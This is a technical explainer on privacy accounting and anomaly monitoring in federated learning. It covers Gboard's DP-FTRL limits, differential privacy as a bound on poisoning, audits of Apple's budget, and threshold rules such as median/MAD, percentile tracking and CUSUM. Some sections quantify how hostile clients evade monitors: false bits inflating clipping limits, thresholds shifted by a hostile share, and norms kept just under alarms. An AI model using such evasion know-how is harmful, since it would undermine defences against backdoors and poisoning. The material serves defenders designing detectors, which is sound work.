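All these accountants use the operator's settings but not the published results. In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) ask how much an accountant could gain by also using the results. In one of their examples, each round has only a small probability $\theta$ of causing any privacy loss. A filter that uses the results can continue until the first loss, after about $1/\theta$ rounds on average, while one that uses only the settings must stop within a fixed number of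 rounds, however small $\theta$ is. The gain can therefore be arbitrarily large. But the decision to stop can itself reveal something about the data, and Taylor and colleagues show that some natural-looking stopping rules break the privacy guarantee for this reason.

### Participation limits in Google's keyboard

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained more than twenty keyboard models with formal privacy guarantees, before it moved to the sealed-hardware design. An earlier Google team had clipped updates, added noise and tested the model for memorised text, but had no formal privacy bound. The usual proof of a strong bound requires the server to pick clients uniformly at random, which it cannot do when phones are available only while charging and on wi-fi.

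Google replaced random selection with limits on participation. A timer on each phone keeps it out of training for a set period after it takes part. The accountant then needs two numbers, the most times any phone took part and the smallest number of rounds between two of its appearances. Engineers compute both after training, so the reported cost reflects what happened and not only what the timers should have ensured. Each round needed at least 6,500 phones, and the noise multiplier was 7. These four models suggest next words:

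| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Timer | Smallest gap | Most participations | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 48 hours | 54 rounds | 8 | 1.86 |
| English (US) | 13 million | 2,800 | 48 hours | 371 rounds | 7 | 1.31 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 144 hours | 526 rounds | 3 | 0.35 |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 144 hours | 622 rounds | 2 | 0.25 |

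The Portuguese model had the weakest guarantee although it trained for the fewest rounds. With 830,000 phones and 6,500 in each round, phones have to be reused after at most about 128 rounds. An earlier version of the Spanish model used a 24-hour timer, had a smallest gap of 313 rounds and reached a $\rho$ of 0.81. Xu and colleagues attribute the later version's lower $\rho$ of 0.35 to its longer gap.

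These values of $\rho$ are higher than $T/(2s^2)$ would suggest. For two participations at a noise multiplier of 7, that formula gives about 0.02, but the last model in the table has a $\rho$ of 0.25. The difference arises because the training method, DP-FTRL, adds noise to running totals of the updates rather than to each round separately. It arranges the rounds in a binary tree of partial sums, and in a run of 1,360 rounds each update enters about a dozen of these sums. This raises $\rho$ but reduces the noise that accumulates in the model. At any point the model contains the noise of at most 11 partial sums, whereas noise added separately to each round would have built up over all 1,360 rounds.

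Across all the models, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 4.49 to 13.69 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. The lowest value corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.25, the same $\rho$ as for 50 participations in the earlier example. In that example $\varepsilon$ was lower, at 3.97, mainly because $\delta$ was 10,000 times larger.

Small software choices also change the calculated privacy loss. The team tested a method that adjusts the clipping limit during training by privately tracking typical update norms, but each new limit required restarting the noise tree, which complicated the accounting. With secure aggregation, phones round their updates to whole numbers. This can push an update's norm slightly above $C$, so the privacy accounting has to use the larger norm.

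The published totals cover a single training run and omit the modest privacy loss from tuning the settings and choosing which version of the model to release. The guarantee applies to each device, so someone who trains on two phones gets weaker protection. It holds only for phones that follow the algorithm, including the participation limits. If a phone ignores its participation timer, the stated $\varepsilon$ no longer describes that phone's influence, though this doesn't weaken the guarantee for anyone else.

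### How far differential privacy limits poisoning

Differential privacy restricts how much one client can change the outcome of training, which sounds like a defence against poisoning. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, work out how strong this defence is. Let $J(D)$ be the attacker's expected cost on clean data $D$, a number of zero or more that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker changes at most $k$ records to produce poisoned data $\tilde D$, and the training method satisfies the guarantee with $\delta = 0$, then

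$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D).$$

The proof changes one record at a time. Each change can divide the expected cost by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ changes can divide it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. By the same argument, an outcome with probability $p$ on clean data has probability at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p$ after poisoning. When the guarantee protects whole clients, $k$ is the number of poisoned clients.

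The factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ grows very quickly:

| | 1 poisoner | 5 poisoners | 10 poisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| $\varepsilon = 3.97$ | 53 | 420 million | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ |

Suppose a backdoor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing by accident. At $\varepsilon = 3.97$, two poisoners could raise that chance to at most 28%. With three, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the chance. Across Google's keyboard models, the maximum factor by which a single phone could multiply such a chance ranges from about 89 to about 880,000. A nonzero $\delta$ weakens the protection further, and Ma and colleagues note that a finite number of changes to the training data might then reduce the quantity the attacker is minimizing to zero.

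The experiments suggest that the defence works better than the theorem guarantees, though it still fails once the attacker controls enough data. The attacker knew the full training set and the training method, and used gradient descent to find the most damaging changes. In one test, on an artificial set of 317 points with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker tried to move the model towards chosen parameters. The expected cost, which the attacker wanted to minimise, was 3.43 after changing 10 points and 1.20 after changing all of them.

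Ma and colleagues then tested the attack on real data. With medical records of 310 patients and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack made the model lean towards classifying a cluster of ten abnormal spines as normal. With 1,598 wine samples and $\varepsilon = 1$, poisoning 100 samples (about 6%) substantially raised the predicted quality of a bad wine. In every test the attack did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest this could be because the theorem does not account for how the particular model learns, or because their attacks were not strong enough.

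For keyboard-scale training, the clipping limit $C$ is a more useful bound than $\varepsilon$. With 6,500 equally weighted phones in a round, one phone can move the average by at most $C/6{,}500$, and the server can enforce this limit when it sees individual updates. The stated $\varepsilon$ depends on limiting how often each phone participates, and a poisoner can evade that limit by ignoring its phone's timer.

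### Noise that clients add themselves

When the coordinator adds the noise, it can measure each update's norm first, but outsiders who see only the published models cannot. Google's smallest keyboard model in the 2023 work has 2.4 million parameters. For that model, with a noise multiplier of 7 and 6,500 clients, a single draw of noise has a length of about $1.7C$ after averaging, while the average update has a length of at most $C$.

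In other designs, clients add noise before they send anything, so that they don't have to trust the coordinator. This noise swamps the norm. If a model has $d$ parameters and each gets independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With 1.4 million parameters and $\sigma = 0.01$, that is about 11.8. Suppose clients first clip their updates to a length of 1. The noise points in a random direction, nearly at right angles to the update, so the lengths combine as in a right-angled triangle:

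$$\sqrt{11.83^2 + 1^2} \approx 11.87.$$

A client with an empty update therefore sends a vector of length 11.83, and one with an update at the limit sends a vector of length 11.87. A client that skips the noise sends a vector of length at most 1, so a norm check can catch a client that fails to protect itself or has a software bug.

The same check is poor protection against poisoning. Clipping to 1 would now shrink honest updates to about a twelfth of their size, so the coordinator has to accept updates with norms of nearly 12. An attacker can leave out the random noise and send a harmful update of norm 11.8, the same as everyone else's. Among 100 clients, this can move the average by about 0.118 in a round, compared with 0.01 if no client added noise and the coordinator clipped to 1.

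A coordinator can estimate the squared length of a client's update by subtracting the expected squared length of the noise, 140, from the squared length it receives. Chance variation in the noise makes the estimate uncertain by about 0.17, so an honest update at the limit would give roughly $1 \pm 0.17$. But this works only because noise of 0.01 protects very little. The noise from 100 clients adds up to a standard deviation of 0.1 on the total, a noise multiplier of 0.1, and each round adds 50 to $\rho$. To reach the multiplier of 10 used earlier, each client would have to add noise of 1 to every parameter. The noise vector would then be about 1,183 long and the uncertainty in the squared length about 1,670, far too large to detect a squared length of 1. Noise strong enough to give clients real privacy therefore prevents the coordinator from measuring the length of their updates.

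### When the total stops rising

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* that privacy loss can level off during long training. In the examples so far, the total rises with every participation, which suggests that long training eventually uses up any budget. In their setting, every client clips each gradient to length $V$, takes $K$ local steps, and adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter before sending its model. The guarantee covers a change to one record, and the main theorem covers only the final model. The analysis also assumes a smooth error surface, on which gradients change gradually as the parameters change.

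The clearest case is a learning rate that falls from round to round, as $\eta/(t+1)$ in round $t$, counting from zero. Changing one record can then shift the average of $m$ clients' models by at most $2\eta V K / (m(t+1))$, while the averaged noise keeps a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Half the square of the ratio is the round's cost:

$$\rho_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\eta V K}{\sqrt{m}\,\sigma}\right)^2 \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}.$$

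The sum of $1/(t+1)^2$ over all rounds never exceeds about 1.64. If the privacy loss in the first round is 0.1, the total for the whole run stays below 0.165, however long it lasts. Sun and colleagues reach a similar bound, with 2 in place of 1.64. Adding the losses from each round is enough to prove the bound, so it holds even if an observer sees every intermediate model, as the clients in federated training do. The total levels off because the updates shrink while the noise stays the same size.

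The result would be more surprising with a constant learning rate, since simply adding up a privacy loss of 0.1 per round gives 100 after 1,000 rounds. Sun and colleagues compare the run on the original data with a run on the changed data by constructing a third sequence of models that starts on one run and ends on the other. A coefficient between 0 and 1 controls how far the sequence moves in each round, and they choose the coefficients that minimise the privacy loss.

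This step appears to have a gap, because the minimisation doesn't enforce the upper limit of 1. For example, if there are two rounds in which local training doubles any distance between models and the changed record adds a shift of 1, the formula gives a first coefficient of 1.2, which would require a negative distance between two models. Enforcing the limit gives the ordinary total again. So the ceiling for falling learning rates holds, but the published proof doesn't establish one for constant rates.

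A ceiling can also be too high to protect anyone. Sun and colleagues ran tests with 20 clients, 5 local steps and a clipping limit of 10. With those settings, if the learning rate starts at 0.1 and each client adds noise of 0.1, the formula above levels off at a $\rho$ of about 411, which means an $\varepsilon$ of more than 500. In a related test with 20 clients and 50 local steps, noise of that size already cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 60% to 43%.

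### Testing the guarantee by attack

The accountant's total is an upper bound that depends on the software doing what its designers intended. An audit can test it from the other direction. The auditor trains many models with a marked client and many without, and tries to tell from each model whether the client took part. Under $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, the detection rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false alarm rate, plus $\delta$. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the true privacy loss:

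$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{detection rate} - \delta}{\text{false alarm rate}}.$$

Suppose an operator claims an $\varepsilon$ of 3.97, and an auditor reports detecting a client in 30% of the models trained with it and 0.2% of those trained without it. These rates give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of about 5.0, which contradicts the claim. But with 1,000 models of each kind, the false alarm rate would rest on only two cases, and allowing for sampling error lowers the bound to about 3.8, which is consistent with the claim. With 10,000 models of each kind, the bound is about 4.6 after the same allowance, which still contradicts it. Audits of this sort can therefore require training thousands of models, and a failed attack proves little, because a better one might have succeeded.

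Sun and colleagues tested their theory with attacks, though not in a way that yields such a bound. In one experiment, the attacker intercepted models in transit from 100 clients and tried to identify 10 target clients. The success rates were:

| Noise per parameter | 200 rounds | 600 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
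| 1.0 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Sun and colleagues take the results as evidence that privacy loss levels off. The results with noise of 0.1 fit that reading, but at 0.01 the rate was still rising at the last measurement, and with 10 targets each client accounts for 10 percentage points of the rate. They don't report a false alarm rate, so the results can't be converted into a value of $\varepsilon$. The attacker also saw models that clients sent during training, while the theorem concerns the final model.

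In another test, the attacker tried to recover the labels of CIFAR-10 images. With noise of 0.1, the attacker's accuracy rose from 17.7% after 100 rounds to 22.5% after 400 and 22.8% after 500. Without noise, it rose from 36.5% to 65.4% and was still climbing. Constant noise slowed these attacks, but the tests don't show how well a stronger attacker would do.

### What an audit of Apple's software found

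An auditor can also read the software. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, did this for a system that collected emoji, new words and other usage data from people who had opted in. The system kept a privacy budget for every device, though it was not federated learning, since each computer sent randomised data instead of model updates. Apple had not published its settings, so the researchers decompiled the code, traced it as it ran, and watched how the budget database and the outgoing reports changed when they typed emoji or edited the configuration files.

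The privacy loss for each item was 1 or 2, as is common in research. The total was much higher, because the system topped up the budget every day:

| Data type | Loss per item | Items per day | Permitted daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

A budget that renews every day limits the average daily loss but not the total, so the permitted total loss after a year would be 5,840. The links feature did not seem to work on Macs yet, so the largest possible loss there was 6 a day, compared with 14 on the iPhone software of the time.

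It also allowed bursts, because unused allowance carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days had a balance of 20. If that person then typed 20 emoji in ten languages, the system would send ten on one day and ten on the next, for a loss of 10 each day instead of the usual 1. An alert on daily privacy loss would have caught the jump, but a check on the balance alone would not, because the balance never went below zero. The balance also counted items rather than privacy loss, so sending a new word, with a loss of 2, reduced it by one, just as sending an emoji did.

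Apple's code capped the loss per item at 2 and rejected attempts to raise it through the configuration files, which were also hard to change. The balance had less protection, since anyone with administrator access could edit it in the database and make the computer send more. Tang and colleagues saw the balance jump twice in six months and could not explain why, but they suspected that Apple's servers might have triggered the change.

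The settings also changed between versions without any announcement of the effect on privacy. One macOS update raised the daily allowance for new words from one to two. In a test version of iOS 11, the researchers found that the permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29. They could find these changes because the budget and its settings were stored on the user's device. In a federated system where the coordinator keeps these records, clients and outside researchers could not inspect them unless the operator published them.

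## How alarm thresholds are calculated

Unlike the privacy accountant's total, update norms vary unpredictably between honest clients and from round to round, so a monitor needs a rule for deciding which norms are too large. Suppose ten clients return updates with these norms:

$$0.8,\ 0.9,\ 0.9,\ 1.0,\ 1.0,\ 1.0,\ 1.1,\ 1.1,\ 1.2,\ 20$$

One of the most common rules fails to flag the 20, although anyone reading the list would pick it out. The rules below also work for other measurements that give one number per client, such as response times.

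### Fixed limits

The simplest rule flags every client whose norm exceeds a constant. A constant of 2 flags the client with a norm of 20 but not the other nine, and no client can shift the threshold by sending unusual updates.

The operator has to choose a fixed norm limit before training starts, but normal norms differ widely between tasks. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) tracked norms on six public federated tasks, including handwriting recognition and next-word prediction. On five tasks, about 90% or more of the norms stayed below 3.6 throughout training, while on the sixth, about 90% or more stayed above 16. A limit of 4 would therefore flag few clients on the five tasks and nearly all clients on the sixth.

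Some designs instead set thresholds as fixed ratios to the group's typical update size, with a lower limit as well as an upper one. *PoCQ* (2026), a defence for federated training without a central server, compares the size of each weight matrix in an update with the group's median for that matrix. A very high ratio suggests a scaled-up attack, and a very low one suggests a free rider. *PoCQ* rejects an update only if several matrices fall outside the permitted range, because an honest client with unusual data may deviate in just one.

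### Limits based on the mean

Many monitors flag a client whose norm lies more than three standard deviations above the mean:

$$\|\Delta_k\| > \bar{x} + 3s.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the round's norms and $s$ is their standard deviation, which measures their spread. If the norms from honest clients follow a bell curve, about 0.135% of them exceed this limit. In the example, the mean is 2.9 and the standard deviation is 6.01, so the limit is 20.9 and the norm of 20 does not trigger an alarm.

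The rule would also pass a norm of two million. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a guide for quality-control engineers, explain why. Suppose $n-1$ clients have norm $x$ and one has norm $x + ny$. The mean is then $x+y$ and the standard deviation is $y\sqrt{n}$, so the outlier lies

$$\frac{ny-y}{y\sqrt{n}} = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

standard deviations above the mean, however large $y$ is. No value in a sample of $n$ can lie further out. With ten clients the maximum is 2.85, so a consortium of ten hospitals that uses this rule will never see an alarm. With 11 clients the maximum is 3.02, and an alarm becomes barely possible.

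Lowering the limit for small groups fixes part of the problem. Grubbs' test, which the US standards agency NIST documents, adjusts the limit to the number of values. For ten values and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the limit is 2.29 standard deviations from the mean, and the 20 lies further out than that. But if a second client sends 20 in place of the 1.2, the standard deviation rises to 8.0, each 20 lies only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the test misses both.

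The three-standard-deviation rule can miss enormous gradient norms when many clients send them. If a share $p$ of clients send the same enormous norm, that norm is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean. This equals 3 when $p$ is 10%, so the rule misses any such group that makes up a tenth of the clients or more.

The older detector in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) excludes every update whose anomaly score exceeds the round's average. If the ten norms are used as scores, the threshold is 2.9 and the rule excludes only the attacker's update, which has a norm of 20. Without the attacker, the average falls to 1.0 and the rule excludes three honest clients. The rule excludes at least one client in every round unless all the scores are equal.

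### Limits based on the median

The median is the middle value of a sorted list, and one extreme norm barely affects it. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, measures spread in the same way: it is the median distance from the median. For a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.4826 times the MAD, so the equivalent of the three-standard-deviation rule is

$$\|\Delta_k\| > \text{median} + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}.$$

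In the example, the median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, which puts the limit at about 1.44. The rule flags the value of 20 and accepts the honest client's 1.2. The limit would be the same if the 20 were two million. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a multiplier of 3.5, which gives a limit of 1.52.

*TinyGuard* (2026), a defence for devices with little computing power, combines norms with other statistics into anomaly scores. It sets its threshold at the median score plus two to three times the median absolute deviation (MAD), without multiplying the MAD by the scaling constant 1.4826. If honest scores followed a bell curve, a multiplier of 3 would flag about 2% of them, roughly 16 times as many as with the constant.

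Norms often don't follow a bell curve, since they can't fall below zero but can be very large. Suppose the logarithms of honest norms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of norms lie between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. The scaled median rule then flags about 3.6% of honest clients, compared with 0.135% if the norms themselves followed a bell curve. Applying the rule to the logarithms brings the rate back down to 0.135%.

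The rule also fails when more than half of the norms are identical, because the MAD is then zero. This can happen when clients clip their own updates and most norms end up exactly at the limit. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) switches to the ordinary standard deviation in such rounds.

### Removing a fixed number of clients

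A coordinator can avoid choosing a threshold by ranking the clients and removing the $m$ with the highest scores. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, use this method against backdoors in image classifiers. Clients upload numerical summaries of their images, a detector marks suspicious summaries, and the server excludes the $m$ clients with the most marks. Khan et al. chose ranking so that the operator doesn't have to tune a threshold, but the operator has to know roughly how many attackers there are.

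Setting $m=1$ removes the norm of 20 from the ten, and $m=2$ also removes the norm of 1.2, which came from an honest client. Every removal in a round without attackers is a false alarm, so if the operator assumes that a quarter of clients are hostile, as Khan and colleagues do by default, the false alarm rate in those rounds is 25%.

Their tests suggest that removing too few clients does more harm than removing too many. As the number of remaining attackers rose from one to four, the backdoor's success rate rose from 11.3% to 25.5% on texture images and from 4.7% to 10.1% on pet images. Removing one or two honest clients along with the attackers changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than two percentage points, though that result depends on the remaining clients having similar data.

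### Tracking a percentile

A coordinator can also follow a chosen percentile of the norms from round to round. The method of Andrew and colleagues needs only one bit from each client, which indicates whether its norm is at or below the current limit $C$. If $\bar{b}$ is the share of clients at or below the limit and $\gamma$ is the target share, the server updates the limit by

$$C \leftarrow C \cdot \exp\!\big(-\eta_C(\bar{b}-\gamma)\big).$$

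Suppose the limit is 1.0, the target is the 80th percentile ($\gamma = 0.8$) and the step size $\eta_C$ is 0.2. If 90 of 100 clients have norms at or below the limit, the limit falls to 0.98. If only 60 do, it rises to 1.04. On average, the limit stops changing when exactly 80% of clients have norms at or below it.

Andrew and colleagues also considered a simpler rule that subtracts $\eta_C(\bar{b}-\gamma)$ from the limit. That rule changes the limit by at most $\eta_C$ per round, so it is slow if the right value is 100 and can push the limit below zero if the right value is 0.01. Multiplying the limit by a factor instead avoids both problems. If the target is the median and the starting limit is far too low, the limit grows tenfold every 23 rounds.

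The server needs only the total of the bits, so the method works with secure aggregation. The server can also add noise to the total to hide any one client's bit. With 100 clients and a noise multiplier of 1, Andrew and colleagues calculate that this requires only 0.5% more noise on the updates to keep the same privacy guarantee. They designed the method for clipping and did not test whether it detects attackers. They judged it by the accuracy of the trained models, and clipping to the median norm beat the best fixed limit on three of their six tasks, roughly matched it on two and did worse on one.

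Google's software for federated training uses this method for two separate protections, which TensorFlow's *tff.learning.robust_aggregator* switches on by default. TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning* gives the settings:

| | Clipping | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Update norm | Largest single entry in the update |
| Limit | 80th percentile | Twice the 98th percentile, plus one |
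| Starting estimate of the percentile | 1 | 10 |
| Step size $\eta_C$ | 0.2 | 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) |
| What happens above the limit | The update shrinks to the limit | Zeros replace the update |

In the ten-norm example, the clipping limit would settle between 1.1 and 1.2, and clipping would scale the update with norm 20 down to about that limit. Zeroing would probably not affect this update. If its norm came from a million entries of equal size, each entry would be 0.02, well below the zeroing limit, which is never less than 1. Zeroing can therefore catch a software fault that produces enormous numbers, but it does little against a careful attacker.

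### How many hostile clients it takes to move a limit

Hostile clients can partly control any limit that depends on clients' own updates or reports. Under percentile tracking, if a share $p$ of clients always report that they are above the limit, the reported share at or below it can never exceed $1-p$. If $1-p$ is less than the target $\gamma$, the limit rises without end.

Just over 20% of clients can disable the clipping limit, and with 30% the limit eventually grows tenfold every 115 rounds. Disabling zeroing takes just over 2% of clients, and with 3% its limit grows about tenfold every 100 rounds.

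| Rule | Limit in the ten-norm example | Catches the 20? | Hostile share that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 2 | Yes | None |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 20.9 | No | 10% |
| Median plus three scaled MADs | 1.44 | Yes | 50% |
| 80th percentile | 1.1 to 1.2 | Yes | Just over 20% |
| Twice the 98th percentile, plus one | 39 to 49 | No | Just over 2% |
| Remove the single highest | None | Yes | Any share above one client |

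The fifth row shows the result if the ten numbers are largest entries and the same client sends 20 in every round. That client is 10% of the group, so the tracked percentile rises until it reaches 20.

Smaller groups can still shift a limit modestly. If 10% of clients always report being above the clipping limit, the limit settles at the 89th percentile of honest norms instead of the 80th. If 20% always report being below it, the limit settles at the 75th percentile, and the server clips more honest updates. The limit set by the median rule also shifts when hostile clients are too few to break the rule. When honest norms follow a bell curve and 20% of clients send larger ones, this limit rises from 3 to about 4.5 honest standard deviations above the honest mean. The hostile clients can then send norms just below that level without triggering an alarm.

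If the server sees individual updates, an attacker has to send large ones to raise the limit, but under secure aggregation the attacker only has to send a false bit.

### Counting the false alarms

A low false alarm rate per update can still produce many alarms. If 300 honest clients take part in all of 3,000 rounds, they send 900,000 updates, and a rate of 0.1% produces about 900 false alarms, with at least one in about a quarter of the rounds.

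The consequences are worse if the coordinator permanently excludes a client after its first flag. Over 3,000 rounds, each honest client receives three false flags on average. If these fall at random, the chance that a client receives none is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%, so the rule would exclude around 285 of the 300. In practice, the flags would concentrate on the clients with the most unusual data.

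To find the share of alarms that are correct, write $\pi$ for the hostile share of updates, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate. Then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose 0.1% of the 900,000 updates are hostile, and a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It catches 810 of the 900 hostile updates but also flags 8,991 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. To make half of them correct with the same detection rate, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.09%.

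Published tests often hide this problem because they include many attackers. Kim and colleagues tested their detector with 20 clients, four of them hostile in every round. It rejected 95.2% of hostile updates and 1.65% of honest ones, so about 94% of its rejections were correct. If only 0.1% of updates were hostile and both rates stayed the same, about 5% of its rejections would be correct.

### Adding up small deviations

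Requiring repeated evidence reduces false alarms. If the coordinator in the earlier example divided training into blocks of 20 rounds and excluded a client only after two flags in the same block, it would wrongly exclude about eight clients over the whole run instead of 285, again assuming that false flags fall at random.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, also counts deviations too small to cause a flag on their own. Engineers have long used it to monitor factory output. The monitor converts each measurement to $y_t$, the number of standard deviations above its normal mean, and keeps a running total:

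$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + y_t - a).$$

The allowance $a$ is normally half the shift that the engineer wants to detect. The alarm sounds when the total $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$, and a second total detects downward shifts in the same way. Typical values are $a = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

Suppose a hospital's norms usually average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an attacker who takes over its computer raises every norm to 1.1. All of them stay well below a three-standard-deviation limit of 1.3. But each is one standard deviation above average, so it adds $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ to the total, which passes 5 in the eleventh round.

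*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares the average number of measurements before each rule raises an alarm, for measurements that follow a bell curve:

| Shift in the mean | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
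| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a small lasting shift about four times as fast as the other rule but is slightly slower to detect a large one, so engineers often run both. Starting CUSUM's running total at $h/2$ instead of zero cuts the detection delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.4 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent. A coordinator could use this setting for a client that has just returned from a suspension.

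The standard settings still produce too many alarms for a large federation. They give one false alarm per 465 measurements, or about 1,930 in 900,000 updates. Raising the threshold $h$ from 5 to 6 cuts the number to about 700 but delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by about two rounds.

A cumulative test needs a history for each client, so it suits hospitals better than phones. It cannot detect an attacker whose gradient norms look normal from the start.

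### Calibrating on clean runs

The false alarm rates in the CUSUM table assume that the monitored values follow a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. Xie, Xian and colleagues (*Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, 2023) point out that there is no convincing model for how federated updates are distributed, which are intermediate steps of a calculation and not measurements of a stable process. The operator can instead measure the false alarm rate on runs without attackers.

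Kim and colleagues' detector deliberately worsens each client's model on ten clean images and measures how the model responds. To set the alarm threshold, they ran training with honest clients only, recorded how many scaled median absolute deviations each client's score was above the median, and chose the value that 2% of scores exceeded, which was 2.03. They kept this threshold fixed for the tests with attackers. The resulting false alarm rate was 1.65%, close to the 2% target, and it stayed between 1.41% and 2.05% across four different sets of ten images.

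A threshold calibrated for one model may not work for another. When Kim and colleagues changed the model and the image set but kept the threshold, the average success rate of the backdoor attacks rose from 0.53% to 26.13%. Competing detectors did worse on the new task, and the test did not include a recalibrated threshold, so it does not show how much of the rise came from keeping the old threshold.

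Low false alarm rates require a lot of clean data. If an operator wants a limit that 0.1% of honest updates exceed, 1,000 clean updates would provide only about one example above it. With 25,000 there would be about 25, which still leaves a random error of roughly 20% in the rate. Updates from the same client tend to resemble one another, so the operator needs more updates than this calculation suggests. The operator also has to be sure that the training runs were clean, because updates from any attackers present would affect the limit meant to detect them.

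Xie and colleagues need less data because they use ranks. They assume that the first rounds are free of attacks, and the server uses those rounds to learn the main directions in which honest updates vary. In later rounds, the server measures how much of each update lies outside those directions, ranks the clients by that amount, and runs a cumulative test on each client's ranks. If all clients are honest and have the same kind of data, each is equally likely to get any rank, whatever distribution the updates follow. The operator can therefore calculate the false alarm rate in advance.

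With ten clients, for example, an honest client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ranking highest in five given rounds in a row. The calculation fails when clients hold different kinds of data, such as when one of them is a children's hospital. Xie and colleagues assume throughout that all clients hold the same kind of data, and they tested the method on handwritten digits.

### Keeping up with drift

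Even a well-calibrated limit can become outdated during a single run. Honest updates may shrink as the model converges, but Andrew and colleagues found that norms changed differently on each of their six tasks. On a task that used Shakespeare's plays, the middle 80% of norms at different stages of training lay between 0.25 and 3.6.

If typical norms fall from 1.0 to 0.25 and the operator keeps the early limit of 1.44, an attacker can send updates with nearly six times the typical norm without triggering an alarm. If norms rise to 1.6 instead, the same limit flags most honest clients.

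Rules that use only the current round's norms, such as the median rule, adjust immediately. Percentile tracking takes longer, especially when norms fall. With TensorFlow's clipping settings, the limit can rise by up to 17% in a round but fall by at most 4%, so if norms drop to a quarter of their original size, the limit needs at least 35 rounds to catch up. The estimate used for zeroing can rise more than ninefold in one round but fall by less than 5%. TensorFlow's developers chose a large step size so that the zeroing limit would quickly reach a value somewhat above the largest norm seen so far.

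Drift is a particular problem for cumulative tests because they flag any lasting change. If every client's norm falls from 1.0 to 0.9 because training is going well, a test that still uses the old mean will soon flag every client. The coordinator can avoid this by standardizing each norm with the current round's median and MAD before adding it to the client's total. Using ranks also avoids the problem, because they do not change when all the norms shrink by the same factor.

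### Matching the limit to the response

Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend strict, formal rules for discarding data and much looser ones for deciding what to investigate. TensorFlow's defaults follow the same pattern. Clipping affects about a fifth of updates and usually has little effect on an honest client, while zeroing removes an update entirely and applies only far above the 98th percentile.

When an alarm triggers logging, a false alarm mainly takes up staff time. If the 3,000 rounds take 30 days, a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives 30 false flags a day. A team that can investigate only three a day would need a rate of 0.01%, or it could record every flag and examine only the clients flagged several times.

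Excluding an update makes sense when the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss. The detector that was right in 8% of its alarms raised about 11 false alarms for every correct one, so excluding the updates it flags makes sense only if accepting a hostile update does more than about 11 times as much damage as losing an honest one.

Clipping needs much weaker evidence. Shortening an honest update from 1.2 to 1.1 removes about 8% of its length. If the loss is proportional to the length removed, clipping at the same 11-to-1 ratio is worthwhile even if the damage it prevents is slightly less than the loss of one whole honest update.

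Stopping the run affects everyone, so a single flagged client is rarely reason enough to do it. With 300 clients and a 0.1% false alarm rate, a round has 0.3 false flags on average. If false flags occur independently, a run of 3,000 rounds has about a 1 in 20 chance of including a round with five or more. Stopping at five flags would therefore rarely interrupt a healthy run by chance. A faulty app update could still trigger the rule by changing many honest clients' gradient norms at once, but that would also be a good reason to stop.

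## What update norms catch and miss in simulated attacks

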